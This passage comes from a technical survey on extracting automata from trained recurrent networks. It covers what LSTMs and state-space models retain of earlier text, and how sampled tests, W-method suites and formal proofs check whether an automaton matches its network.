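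Okudono and colleagues tested this on two-layer LSTMs with 50 units, trained to imitate random weighted automata with 10 to 20 states. When the training strings were uniformly random, the guided search was about as accurate as trying strings in order of length for a similar amount of time. Both had a mean squared error a little over 0.0004, or a typical error of about 0.02 on outputs between 0 and 1. The guided search did better when the training strings followed a restrictive pattern. Many strings then look nothing like the training data, and the network's arbitrary outputs on them do little to improve the automaton.

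The extracted automata usually had a few times as many states as the originals, but they ran about 1,300 times faster than the LSTMs. The method also extracted automata from an LSTM that scored strings by how deeply their balanced brackets were nested. These automata approximated the network up to some depth, though no weighted automaton can compute this score at every depth.

### What next-symbol training achieves

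Extraction can recover a source only if the network has learned it, and Borenstein, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *What Languages are Easy to Language-Model?*, show that this often fails even for small probabilistic automata. They generated 2,100 random automata with 2 to 16 states and 2 to 16 symbols, sampled 20,000 strings from each and trained about 15,000 recurrent networks and 15,000 transformers of various sizes. The table gives the average KL divergence, in bits, between the automaton and the trained model:

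| States | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent networks | 2.6 | 6.9 | 8.3 | 7.7 | 8.6 | 10.7 | 11.1 |
| Transformers | 8.8 | 13.7 | 14.4 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 14.4 | 15.3 |

A divergence of 11 bits is large, since it means that the automaton typically gives its own strings about 2,000 times the probability that the network gives them. Part of the divergence comes from small errors that accumulate over a whole string, and longer strings were harder to model. Borenstein and colleagues could not tune the training for each automaton, which may have hurt the transformers in particular. They describe the recurrent networks as LSTMs in one place and as Elman networks in another, so it is unclear which kind the figures are for.

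The rank of the matrix that lists each state's next-symbol scores predicted difficulty better than the number of states did. These scores are the logarithms of the probabilities, up to a constant, and the rank is the number of independent patterns they contain. For recurrent networks, an increase of one standard deviation in the rank added 4.1 bits to the divergence, compared with 0.7 bits for the number of states.

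Borenstein and colleagues also prove that, to reproduce the automaton exactly, a network needs at least as many hidden units as the rank. This tightens the size bound that Svete and Cotterell found for some families of automata.

In *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (December 2025), Cao and Vempala prove a more optimistic result about next-symbol training. They show that minimising the next-symbol loss can produce a recurrent network that passes every test of limited size for distinguishing its output from real text. Each test takes a prefix from the training distribution and the next $k$ symbols, which are either real or generated by the network. The network passes if the test's average answer differs by at most $\varepsilon$ between the two cases.

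The proof turns any successful test into a way to improve the model. Suppose a test gives 1 more often on generated text than on real text, by an average of $a > \varepsilon$. Cao and Vempala divide the text into blocks of $k$ symbols and make the continuations that trigger the test less likely. This reduces the loss per symbol by at least

$$\frac{a^2}{4k},$$

and a somewhat larger recurrent network can carry out the correction. So if moving to that larger size lowers the smallest achievable loss by less than $\varepsilon^2/4k$, no successful test can exist. For $k = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this threshold is 0.00025. The training procedure never needs to know the tests, and with high probability it only has to compare two network sizes. The size of the network grows with $k$, $1/\varepsilon$ and the size of the tests, but not with the length of the text.

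The theorem assumes that training finds the smallest loss possible for each network size, which gradient descent may not do. The networks it describes may also need a number of update steps that grows exponentially with $k$, while an ordinary LSTM takes one step per symbol. The poor results of Borenstein and colleagues therefore don't contradict the theorem.

A network could meet the guarantee and still have quite different hidden states from the ones an observer expects. On the two-state source, the ten-state automaton's predictions are wrong at only 1.1% of positions, and by less than 0.05 each time. Over a window of ten symbols, these errors give any test, however large, an advantage of at most about 0.005. A network that tracked the belief exactly and one that counted 1s only up to nine would both pass at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, so we cannot tell from a pass which of the two networks training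 has produced.

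## What LSTMs trained on natural text keep of a prefix

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the language or the random source, so they had a correct machine to compare the network with. Nobody has such a machine for English prose or C code. We can still ask what a trained LSTM keeps of earlier text, for how long, and whether its memory looks like a finite set of classes, a counter, or something that fades gradually. Most of the evidence on LSTMs dates from 2015 to 2019.

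### Quotes, brackets and line lengths

Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2016), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained recurrent networks to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the source code of the Linux kernel. They coloured the text by the value of one LSTM cell component at a time. One component switched on inside quotation marks and off outside them. Others switched on inside comments or inside the condition after an "if", and one increased with the depth of the code's indentation. Another started each line at a high value and fell with every character until the line break.

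The quote component behaves like the two-state automaton for an even number of 1s, with quotation marks in place of the 1s. It held its value through a quotation of about 230 characters, although training passed error signals back over only 100 characters. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that it formed on shorter quotations and then generalised to longer ones. The line-length component is a counter, but lines in the novel are only about 70 characters long, so a finite number of values is enough.

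Karpathy estimated in 2015 that only about 5% of components had an interpretable function. The paper also shows only selected examples and does not test how disabling one of those components affects the predictions. Even if every component were readable, the automaton might be too large to read, since ten independent on-off features and 70 positions in a line already give 2¹⁰ × 70 = 71,680 combinations.

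Karpathy and colleagues tested whether the LSTMs used information from far back by comparing them with a model that predicts the next character from the last 20. Such a model is a finite automaton whose state is those 20 characters. The best LSTM had a lower loss on both texts (1.082 against 1.195 on the novel, and 0.840 against 0.889 on the code). Its advantage in predicting a closing brace grew with the distance from the opening brace up to about 60 characters, then stayed roughly constant.

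The LSTM did not use all of the preceding text. If it failed to predict the letters of a name such as "Mary" the first time, it almost always failed in the same way the second time. Models that used at most nine preceding characters could also have corrected 18% of the best LSTM's errors.

The gate values partly support a discrete description. Karpathy and colleagues found that gates in the second and third layers were mostly close to 0 or 1, as in Merrill's saturated networks. Gates in the first layer usually took intermediate values, which they could not explain.

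### Where word order stops mattering

Memory of earlier words looks much less like a list of states. In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) tested LSTM language models trained on newspaper text or Wikipedia articles by altering the preceding words. They measured the change in perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

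Limiting the context to the last 150 words of newspaper text, or the last 250 of Wikipedia text, raised perplexity by just 1% compared with unlimited context. The amount of useful context depended on the word being predicted. For determiners such as "the", only about the last ten words mattered, while predictions of rare words benefited from more than 200.

Word order mattered over a shorter range. Shuffling a 20-word stretch had a large effect only within the most recent 20 words. Shuffling everything more than 50 words back had almost no effect, but replacing those words with unrelated text made predictions worse. The network therefore still used the identity of those distant words, but not their order.

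The LSTM seemed to retain mainly the rough topic of distant text, not a precise list of its words. Khandelwal and colleagues tested its predictions of words that had appeared earlier in the text, but only more than 50 words back. Deleting just those earlier appearances raised perplexity by 2%, while deleting all the distant text raised it by 12%.

The LSTM's memory of a prefix is graded. A finite automaton could approximate it by keeping the last few hundred words, but would need an impractical number of states. With the newspaper model's vocabulary of 10,000 words, keeping just the last 20 words in order takes 10⁸⁰ states. The LSTM presumably merges most of these sequences, but the experiment does not show which ones.

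These distances may not be fixed limits. The networks had never seen shortened or shuffled text in training, so part of the increase in perplexity may come from unfamiliar input. Khandelwal and colleagues compare their model with a 2017 LSTM trained on short contexts. With 13 words of context, that LSTM's perplexity was about 8% higher than with unlimited context, compared with 25% higher for their own model. Perplexity is also an average, so it can hide a long-range dependency that affects only a few words, such as the need to close a bracket opened 300 words earlier.

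### Counting to the middle of a sequence

In *LSTMs Exploit Linguistic Attributes of Data*, Liu, Levy and colleagues (2018) gave an LSTM a more exact memory task, which was to read a sequence of fixed length and then output the middle word. The test sequences contained only random rare words, so the network could not succeed by guessing common ones.

The length of sequence an LSTM could handle depended on its training data. With 50 units, an LSTM trained on uniformly random words managed only 10 words, while one trained on real newspaper text managed 160. With more units, networks trained on real text reached 300 words, the longest length tested, but networks trained on uniformly random words did not improve even with 800 units. Liu and colleagues suggest that regularities in language let the network partly reduce its loss before it has learned the task.

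They then examined a 100-unit network that solved the task at length 300. A linear regression on its whole cell vector predicted the number of words read so far, with an $R^2$ of 0.998. Two individual units reached 0.919 and 0.901. The values of these two units rose steadily until the middle word and then dropped to nearly zero.

The network counts words, then stores one. Because the length is fixed, a finite automaton can do the same. It needs 151 states to count from 0 to 150 words and one for each of the 10,000 words it might store, for a total of 10,151. The result shows that training on text can produce this mechanism, but Liu and colleagues trained the network only to recall a word, so it doesn't show what a language model normally keeps.

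### Units that carry grammatical number

The clearest evidence of finite classes in an LSTM language model comes from subject–verb agreement. In "the boys near the car greet the guy", the network has to retain the plural number of "boys" past the singular noun "car" to predict "greet". In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied a network with two layers of 650 units each, trained on Wikipedia. They set each unit to zero in turn and checked whether the network still gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one.

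Two units stood out, numbers 776 and 988. These are the accuracies when the noun in between differs in number from the subject:

| Subject | Adverb before the verb | Full network | Without 776 | Without 988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | no | 92.0% | 48.0% | small change |
| Plural | yes | 99.2% | 63.7% | small change |
| Singular | no | 87.2% | small change | 54.2% |
| Singular | yes | 91.2% | small change | 54.0% |

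Both units store number the way the LSTM equations suggest. The input gate opens at the subject, then closes while the forget gate stays near 1, which protects the stored value from the noun between the subject and the verb. A third unit, 1150, helps control these gates. It is active from the subject to the verb, and its weights push the forget gates of both number units towards 1 and their input gates towards 0. When its activity drops after the verb, the number units can take in a new value.

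Together, these units resemble a small automaton with one class for singular, one for plural and a signal for when to update. The evidence here is stronger than that for the quote component because disabling a unit changed the network's answers as predicted.

This small automaton describes only part of the network. Lakretz and colleagues found ten other units, called short-range units, that carried the number of the most recent noun. These units also form nearly finite classes, but they indicate the wrong verb form when that noun differs in number from the subject. The long-range units were almost always right even when the network chose the wrong verb form, possibly because the short-range units outweighed them. The network can therefore answer incorrectly even when a probe finds the correct number in its hidden state.

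Lakretz and colleagues left sentences with a relative clause out of their agreement tests. A clause with its own subject and verb can require the network to store two grammatical numbers at once, and it is unclear where the network would store the second.

### Automata from text classifiers

Several groups have tried to extract a whole automaton from networks that process natural language. The first obstacle is the size of the vocabulary. In *Extracting Weighted Finite Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks for Natural Languages*, Wei, Zhang and Sun (2022) studied an LSTM that sorts news titles into seven categories. The dataset contains 20,317 different words, so L\* would need that many extra rows for every state.

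This method clusters the network's outputs instead of its hidden vectors. After each word, the classifier gives a probability for every category, and k-means groups similar sets of probabilities into states. The method then counts how often each word moves the network from one state to another. These counts produce a weighted automaton with one matrix per word, in which each row gives the probabilities of the next state given the current one.

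Most of these rows are empty. The news data contain 205,927 words, and Wei and colleagues estimate that the median word occurs about twice. With 40 states there are 812,680 combinations of a state and a word, so at least 74% of them never occur in the original data. If the empty rows are set to zero, the automaton's weights become zero on many sentences.

Wei and colleagues fill an empty row for word $\sigma$ and state $i$ with

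$$E_\sigma[i,j] = \beta\,B_\sigma[i,j] + (1-\beta)\,\delta_{ij}.$$

Here $B_\sigma[i,j]$ averages the word's observed transitions from other states, with more weight on states whose outputs resemble those of $i$. The term $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise, so it keeps the automaton in its current state. In the main experiments $\beta$ was 0.3, so an empty row mostly leaves the state unchanged, as if the word had not appeared.

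They added two further corrections. One gives every transition an extra chance $\alpha$ of staying in the current state, so that more of the earlier context survives. The other creates additional sentences by swapping words for synonyms or replacing them with an "unknown" token. The table shows how often the automaton chose the same final label as the LSTM, for the news titles and for a second LSTM that detects toxic comments:

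| Method | News titles | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros in the empty rows | 26% | 57% |
| Equal probabilities in the empty rows | 60% | 86% |
| Transitions from similar states | 80% | 91% |
| The same, with an extra chance of staying | 82% | 92% |
| The same, with additional sentences | 84% | 94% |

These figures measure agreement with the LSTMs, which were right on 81% of the titles and 90% of the comments. Wei and colleagues compare different ways of filling the rows, but they don't compare their automaton with a simple classifier that ignores word order, so the figures don't show how much the automaton's states contribute.

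Grouping prefixes by their current output leaves out, by design, some of what the LSTM keeps. Two prefixes can have the same output now but need different treatment later. For example, a toxicity classifier might give "you are" and "you are not" the same harmless score, although the next word "stupid" should affect them differently. Grouping by output puts both prefixes in one state, so the middle condition for a state match fails.

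The extra chance of staying does little to restore distant context. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the value used for the titles, the automaton's decision from five words earlier has a weight of 0.6 × 0.4⁵, or about 0.6%, in the current state. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks*, found that this correction made the automaton's probabilities less accurate but improved its labels. On the titles, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between probability distributions, rose from 0.10 to 0.13.

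On natural text, adding states by going from 10 to 50 clusters steadily reduced accuracy for the two simpler ways of filling the rows, because the same data had to cover more transitions. Wei and colleagues' own method was better than both at every size they tried. On small formal languages, by contrast, too many clusters usually did less harm than too few.

The automaton is also too large to read as a diagram. With 40 states, each word has a matrix of 1,600 numbers, or about 32.5 million numbers for the whole vocabulary. Wei and colleagues therefore use the matrices to compare words, since words with similar matrices have similar effects on the classifier. This helps explain individual decisions, but it does not provide a short list of states. The interval labels of Slimi and colleagues might avoid a separate matrix for each word, because networks read words as vectors, but their published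 tests used versions of the Tomita languages.

### Recurrent language models in 2025 and 2026

Recurrent language models remain in use because their memory does not grow with the length of the text. Hochreiter's group introduced xLSTM, a revised LSTM, in 2024. *Linear-Time and Constant-Memory Text Embeddings Based on Recurrent Language Models* (2026) uses the state-space model Mamba-2 to turn texts into vectors. Hybrid models such as NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning combine Mamba-2 layers with attention, which keeps a separate record of earlier tokens. The recurrent state of a hybrid therefore does not determine the next step by itself, just as $h$ does not in an LSTM.

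No one appears to have published an automaton extracted from an xLSTM, Mamba or hybrid model trained on natural text. According to *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026), research on the inner workings of language models still focuses mostly on transformers. Studies of recurrent states test what information can be read from them, but don't sort prefixes into classes.

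Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, trained a decoder to rebuild a text from Mamba's final state. For the smallest model, with 130 million parameters, the overlap between the rebuilt text and the original was 98.6 out of 100 for texts of 4 tokens, 85.0 for 128 tokens and 66.6 for 256. The decoder left out numbers most often. In news text, it omitted 50.8% of them with the smallest model and 22.7% with a model about ten times larger. It also tended to leave out words more often if they were rare in Mamba's training data.

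These losses suggest graded memory, but they are upper limits, because a better decoder might recover more from the same state. The evidence is unclear on whether early or late tokens disappear more often. Hossain and colleagues write that early ones do, but the caption of their plot gives the opposite result.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, looked for concepts that a model has to work out but does not output. For example, a model may have to identify the state that contains the Space Needle before it can say which country borders that state. Wang and Reid measured how small changes in the recurrent state affect the model's final layer, averaged over 1,000 passages of text, which gave them a linear map from the recurrent state to a score for each word.

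On all six types of task in Mamba-2, this map recovered the intermediate concepts better than the same method applied to the residual stream, the vector that passes from layer to layer at the current token. Poetry remained difficult, however. In lists of 80 words, earlier words could still be read from the state as their readability in the residual stream changed.

Wang and Reid also edited the states to replace one concept with another. The edits could make the models name the new concept, but on questions that needed a further step, the models often gave that concept instead of the answer that followed from it. Replacing an automaton's state would change every later answer to match, which these edits did not do reliably.

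## Testing whether the automaton agrees with the network

An extracted automaton is a hypothesis about the network, whichever method produced it. The easiest check is to run the automaton and the network on the same strings and compare their outputs. A single disagreement proves that they differ, but agreement is harder to interpret because how much it shows depends on how many strings the tester tried and how they were chosen.

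### What random tests can establish

Suppose a tester draws strings independently from a fixed distribution, and the two machines disagree on a fraction $p$ of the strings from it. The chance that $n$ strings reveal no disagreement is $(1-p)^n$, which is at most $e^{-pn}$. If $p$ were above $\ln(1/d)/n$, this chance would be below $d$. So after $n$ tests without a disagreement, the tester can say with confidence $1-d$ that

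$$p \le \frac{\ln(1/d)}{n}.$$

For $n = 10{,}000$ and $d = 0.01$, the bound is 0.00046, or about one string in 2,200. Halving the bound takes twice as many tests, but raising the confidence from 99% to 99.9% takes only 50% more. The formula doesn't include the network's size, so the bound holds for an LSTM of any size. The test strings must be new, because agreement on strings that the extraction algorithm used to correct the automaton proves very little.

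The bound does not rule out mistakes on rare strings. There are about a million binary strings of 20 symbols, so 10,000 random tests of that length would miss a mistake on one particular string 99% of the time. The bound also does not cover strings longer than those in the sample, or any other distribution. For example, if a network has perfectly learned Tomita's first language, the strings made only of a's, an automaton that rejects everything agrees with it on all but one in a million random strings of 20 symbols, but disagrees on every string the network accepts.

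### Guarantees built into extraction

Mayr and Yovine (2018), in *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks*, use this kind of bound to answer L\*'s equivalence queries. Since L\* proposes a series of automata, a wrong one gets several chances to pass by luck, so the tests have to become stricter as the run goes on. Mayr (2019), in *Regular Inference over Recurrent Neural Networks*, which extends that work, gives the number of strings for the $i$-th query as

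$$r_i = \left\lceil \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(i \ln 2 + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)\right\rceil .$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable rate of disagreement and $\delta$ is the acceptable risk of error. An automaton that disagrees more often than $\varepsilon$ passes the $i$-th query with probability at most $\delta/2^i$, and these risks add up to at most $\delta$ over the whole run. With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, the first query takes 74 strings and the tenth takes 199. Computer scientists call such a result "probably approximately correct", or PAC.

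To make sure that L\* stops, Mayr and Yovine also end the run when the automaton has too many states or the queries become too long. The automaton it then returns has failed its last test, disagreeing with the network on $k$ of $r$ strings. Mayr shows that one can still bound the disagreement rate with confidence $1-\delta$, by

$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{1}{r-k}\left(\ln\binom{r}{k} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

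For three disagreements in 199 strings, the formula gives 0.087, while the observed rate is 0.015. The formula is conservative, since the standard exact calculation for a proportion gives about 0.04.

One of Mayr's LSTMs learned its language so badly that it misclassified 43% of test strings. Twenty extractions from it, which stopped once the automaton had more than ten states, gave six different automata. All of them disagreed with the LSTM on fewer than 5% of separate test strings. A second LSTM trained on the same language gave eleven automata with 4 to 27 states, and all of them disagreed with it on more than 5% of test strings. A single extraction would not show this variation.

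Another LSTM learned which sequences of actions are valid on a shopping website, and its measured error corresponds to one mistake in 16,000 test sequences. It still accepted an invalid sequence of eight actions in which a customer fills the cart, empties it and then buys. With seven possible actions, there are 5.8 million sequences of that length. Most of the extracted automata correctly rejected this sequence, so they did not reveal the network's mistake.

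A tester worried about a specific kind of mistake can look for it directly. In *On-the-fly Black-Box Probably Approximately Correct Checking of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Mayr, Visca and Yovine (2020) extract an automaton for the network's violations of a given property. If the automaton accepts any string, the network certainly violates the property, and the method returns real examples of violations. If it accepts none, the conclusion that the network satisfies the property is only probably approximately correct.

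### A network that forgets

A network with one unit is enough to show how a test can pass and still mislead. Its update is

$$h_t = \tanh(0.9\,h_{t-1} + 4x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is +1 for "set", −1 for "clear" and 0 for "keep". It starts at $h = 0.95$ and accepts when $h$ is above 0.1. The intended automaton has two states, Set and Clear. It starts in Set, accepts there, and stays where it is on a keep.

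A set takes $h$ above 0.99 whatever came before, and a clear takes it below −0.99. Keeps then pull $h$ towards 0, the only value that $\tanh(0.9h)$ leaves unchanged. After a clear this does no harm, because $h$ stays negative and the network goes on rejecting. From the starting value of 0.95, it eventually causes an error:

| Keeps read | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h$ | 0.950 | 0.694 | 0.339 | 0.182 | 0.104 | 0.094 |

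After any set followed by 16 keeps, the network no longer retains the Set state and rejects a string it should accept.

A tester could try all 21,523,360 strings of up to 15 symbols without finding an error. Of the 43,046,721 strings with 16 symbols, only the one made entirely of keeps fails. Longer random strings hardly help if the three symbols are equally likely. The answer depends only on the last set or clear and the number of keeps after it, and about one long string in 86 million ends in a set followed by at least 16 keeps. Ten thousand tests from this distribution would almost certainly pass, and the bound of 0.00046 would be correct for it. But if 90% of the symbols are keeps and the rest are split evenly between sets and clears, the network would be wrong about 9% of long strings.

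### Test suites that are complete up to a given size

Instead of drawing strings at random, a tester can construct them from the automaton. The classical construction is the W-method, which Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, trace to Chow and Vasilevskii. Each test string has three parts:

- a prefix from a set $C$, which contains the empty string and a string leading to each reachable state of the automaton;
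- any sequence of at most $k+1$ symbols;
- a suffix from a set $W$, which contains the empty string and, for any two states that behave differently, a suffix on which their answers differ.

If the tested system has at most $k$ more states than the (minimal) automaton and passes the whole suite, the two agree on every string. Kruger, Junges and Rot (2024) summarise the proof in two steps in *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning*. First, the suffixes show that the prefixes in $C$ lead the system to at least as many states as the automaton has. At most $k$ states remain, so $k$ further symbols are enough to reach any of them. Second, adding one more symbol tests every transition from every state, and the suffixes check where each transition leads.

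Kocsis and colleagues use a four-state automaton that accepts the strings of a's and b's whose second-to-last symbol is a. Here $C$ contains the empty string, a, aa and ab, and $W$ contains the empty string and a. For $k = 0$, the suite has 14 different strings, and they distinguish this language from every other language accepted by an automaton with at most four states.

The suite grows roughly as the number of symbols to the power $k$. The forgetting network behaves like an automaton with 17 states, one for each number of keeps from 0 to 15 since the last set, and one for rejecting. The intended automaton has two states, so $k$ must be at least 15. The network passes the suite for $k = 14$, which has about 36 million strings. The suite for $k = 15$ has about 108 million, and the network gets exactly one of them wrong.

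Kruger and colleagues make such suites smaller by leaving some symbols out of most of the middle part. In their coffee machine example, leaving out two of the four inputs reduces the suite from 112 strings to 12. One of their rules leaves out inputs that never take the proposed automaton to a new state other than a dead end. This is reasonable for an obsolete button, but on the forgetting network it would leave out "keep", the one symbol that exposes the error. A tester who sees only inputs and outputs can't check whether such an assumption holds. Kruger and colleagues therefore combine several suites and draw more often from those that have already found counterexamples.

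For a trained network, nobody knows a useful value of $k$. Fixed precision limits the number of states, but a single 32-bit number can take about 4.3 billion values. Even a much smaller limit would not help much. The LSTM that Weiss and colleagues trained on email addresses needs at least 134 states, while the intended automaton has 13. Even if someone knew that 134 was the exact number, the middle part of the test strings would have up to 122 symbols from an alphabet of 38, which allows more than $10^{192}$ sequences.

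Kocsis and colleagues extend the W-method to nondeterministic automata, which can be in several states at once, and to automata with integer weights. Their test suites can be much smaller, but they are guaranteed to detect errors in a different set of machines. For example, a nondeterministic automaton needs four states to recognize the strings whose third-to-last symbol is a, and its suite for $k=0$ has 24 strings. The equivalent DFA has eight states. But among DFAs, the 24-string suite is guaranteed to detect errors only in those with at most four states, so a network that behaved like a larger DFA could pass every test and still disagree with the automaton.

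The extension also applies in principle to probabilistic automata, but Kocsis and colleagues point out that it requires exact output probabilities, which people often have to estimate by sampling. A language model outputs its probabilities directly, but they will rarely equal an automaton's exactly, and the theorem does not allow for small differences.

### Letting the automaton guide the search

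An incomplete test suite can still be useful for finding mistakes. *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning* (Muškardin, 2024) describes experiments from 2022 that ran L\* with three ways of finding counterexamples: Weiss and colleagues' search through the hidden states, random sampling with Mayr and Yovine's formula, and a randomised W-method, which returns to states of the current automaton and explores random paths from there.

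The networks were LSTMs and GRUs with two layers of 50 units, trained on the Tomita languages until they classified all the training and validation strings correctly. Each extraction had 500 seconds. The table gives the number of states in the extracted automata, with one representative run per language:

| Tomita language | States needed | Hidden-state search | Random sampling | Randomised W-method |
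|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 25 | 46 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 44 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3,945 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 32 | 4,953 |
| 6 | 3 | 11,975 | 318 | 15,084 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 33 |

Since L\* adds no unnecessary states, a larger automaton proves that a smaller one for the same network was wrong about some strings. Only the network for language 4 showed no sign of departing from its language. Muškardin treats the largest automata as the most accurate, but the evidence does not establish this. An automaton's size shows how many of the network's distinctions the search found, but not how often the two agree on ordinary strings.

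The results for language 3 show why the guided search finds so many counterexamples. In a separate comparison, the search needed 1,428 tests to find the first string on which the network disagreed with the correct five-state automaton. It found each of the next six counterexamples in 4 to 124 tests, because the revised automaton contained a path to the faulty region. Random sampling needed 33,929 tests to find its first counterexample and at least 20,000 for each of the next two, then stopped at 46 states.

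Muškardin also tried to refute automata that the other methods had accepted, this time for a network trained on balanced brackets. Random sampling had accepted one with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.01$, on strings of 4 to 20 symbols. The randomised W-method then found disagreements after 166 tests on average, a rate about six times as high as $\varepsilon$. This doesn't contradict the PAC guarantee, because the W-method's strings came from a different distribution. A search that favoured symbols leading to a new state, which in this language means brackets, needed at most 14 tests. Guided searches also refuted an automaton that the hidden-state search had accepted. Guided searches give no PAC guarantee, since the distribution of test strings changes as the automaton grows.

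Muškardin's team used guided extraction to win TAYSIR, a 2023 competition to extract simple models from trained networks. For one network, an eight-state automaton scored 100% on the test data, but a stronger search produced one with ten states. For another, an 18-state automaton had an error rate of 0.0002%, but a stronger search still found many counterexamples. The smaller automaton may be the better summary for someone who only cares about strings like the test data, but someone looking for inputs that make the network fail needs the larger one.

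### What to state when claiming a match

Anyone who claims that an automaton matches a network should first say what they compared. Marzouk separates two aims that people often confuse: describing the trained network and recovering the language it was meant to learn. In Mayr's work, an LSTM misclassified 43% of strings. The automata extracted from it described the network well, so they could not have recovered the language well.

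A claim that the automaton agrees with the network should state how many strings were tested, how long they were and what distribution they came from. Marzouk recommends testing on longer strings than those used for extraction and reporting the automaton's size, because an automaton that stores the answers to all short strings would score perfectly on them. The claim should also give the proportion of test strings that the network accepts, because an automaton that rejects everything would score well if the network rejects most of them.

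For the forgetting network, an adequate statement would be: "The two-state automaton agreed with the network on all 10,000 fresh strings of 1 to 100 symbols, with every length and every symbol equally likely. With 99% confidence, the two disagree on at most 0.046% of such strings. We did not test longer strings or strings consisting mostly of keeps."

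## Proving that the automaton and the network agree

Tests can confirm that the automaton and the network agree on strings of every length only if the tester knows a limit on the number of states the network has. Without that limit, confirming agreement requires a proof. No algorithm can decide agreement for all recurrent networks that compute with exact numbers, but a proof for one particular network can be very short.

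### A network that simulates a probabilistic automaton

In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) derives the limit from a kind of probabilistic automaton that Michael Rabin introduced. Rabin's automaton moves at random between its states as it reads a string, and accepts the string if the probability of ending in an accepting state reaches a fixed threshold. A PDFA instead assigns probabilities to the symbols of a string.

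Bollig's small example has two states, Q1 and Q2, and reads the symbols a and b. It starts in Q1, which is also the only accepting state. Reading a moves it to Q1 with probability 1/3 and to Q2 with probability 2/3, whatever its current state. Reading b switches it to the other state. The threshold for accepting a string is a probability of 1/2. After the string a, the probability of Q1 is 1/3, so the machine rejects. After ab, the two probabilities are swapped, so Q1 has probability 2/3 and the machine accepts.

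A recurrent network can store these probabilities in its hidden vector. The difficulty is that the automaton has a separate table of transitions for each symbol, while the network has only one recurrent weight matrix. Bollig solves this as Minsky did for ordinary automata, with one unit for each pair of a state and the symbol that led there. Each unit adds up the probability flowing into it, adds 1 if its own symbol has just been read, subtracts 1, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. This is the second step on the string ab:

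| Unit | Incoming probability | From symbol (b) | Bias | Total | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1, reached by a | 1/3 | 0 | −1 | −2/3 | 0 |
| Q2, reached by a | 2/3 | 0 | −1 | −1/3 | 0 |
| Q1, reached by b | 2/3 | 1 | −1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Q2, reached by b | 1/3 | 1 | −1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

A probability is never above 1, so the units for the wrong symbol always end at 0. The output unit adds the values of the two Q1 units, subtracts the threshold and applies the logistic function. The result is at least 1/2 exactly when the automaton accepts.

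This network is easy to match. The probability of Q1 takes only the values 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and a two-state DFA gives the same answers. Reading b switches the DFA between accepting and rejecting, and reading a always leads to rejecting.

Other automata of this kind can reach infinitely many probabilities. One example has two states and reads binary digits. The probability $p$ that it is in its second state starts at 0. Reading a 0 changes $p$ to $p/2$, and reading a 1 changes it to $(1+p)/2$. After the automaton reads 1, 0 and 1, $p$ is 5/8, or 0.101 in binary. The binary digits of $p$ are the input digits in reverse order, so this one probability records the entire string.

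Bollig uses this to encode a puzzle called Post's correspondence problem. Each symbol has two binary translations, and the question is whether some non-empty string has the same translation both ways. Suppose the first translation turns a into 1 and b into 11, and the second turns a into 11 and b into 1. Then ab is a solution, because both translations are 111. No algorithm can solve every such puzzle, even if every symbol's translations must begin with a 1. This restriction ensures that different translations give different numbers.

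Two copies of the digit-reading automaton keep the translations as probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$. Bollig combines them into an automaton that accepts with probability

$$r = \tfrac12\big(p_1 + (1-p_2)\big),$$

which is 1/2 exactly when the translations agree. A further automaton accepts with probability $r(1-r)$, which reaches 1/4 only at $r = 1/2$. For the string ab, $r$ is 1/2. For a alone, $p_1 = 1/2$ and $p_2 = 3/4$, so $r = 3/8$ and $r(1-r) = 15/64$, just under 1/4. With a threshold of 1/4, this last automaton accepts exactly the strings that solve the puzzle.

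No algorithm can therefore decide whether such an automaton accepts any non-empty string. The same is true of recurrent networks with ReLU hidden units, a logistic output compared with 1/2, rational weights and exact arithmetic, because these networks can simulate all such automata. A method that could always determine whether such a network agrees with the one-state automaton that rejects everything would also decide whether the network accepts any non-empty string, so no such method exists.

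The proof depends on hidden units with a continuous range and on exact arithmetic, since every digit of the translation takes up another bit of $p$. In a case Bollig sets as an exercise, the hidden units output only 0 or 1, so the network is a finite automaton and the question becomes decidable.

### Language models

*Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) had already proved similar results for networks that assign probabilities to strings. These networks have a single layer of ReLU units with rational weights, and they compute with exact arithmetic. They take one step per symbol, and a softmax turns their output scores into next-symbol probabilities.

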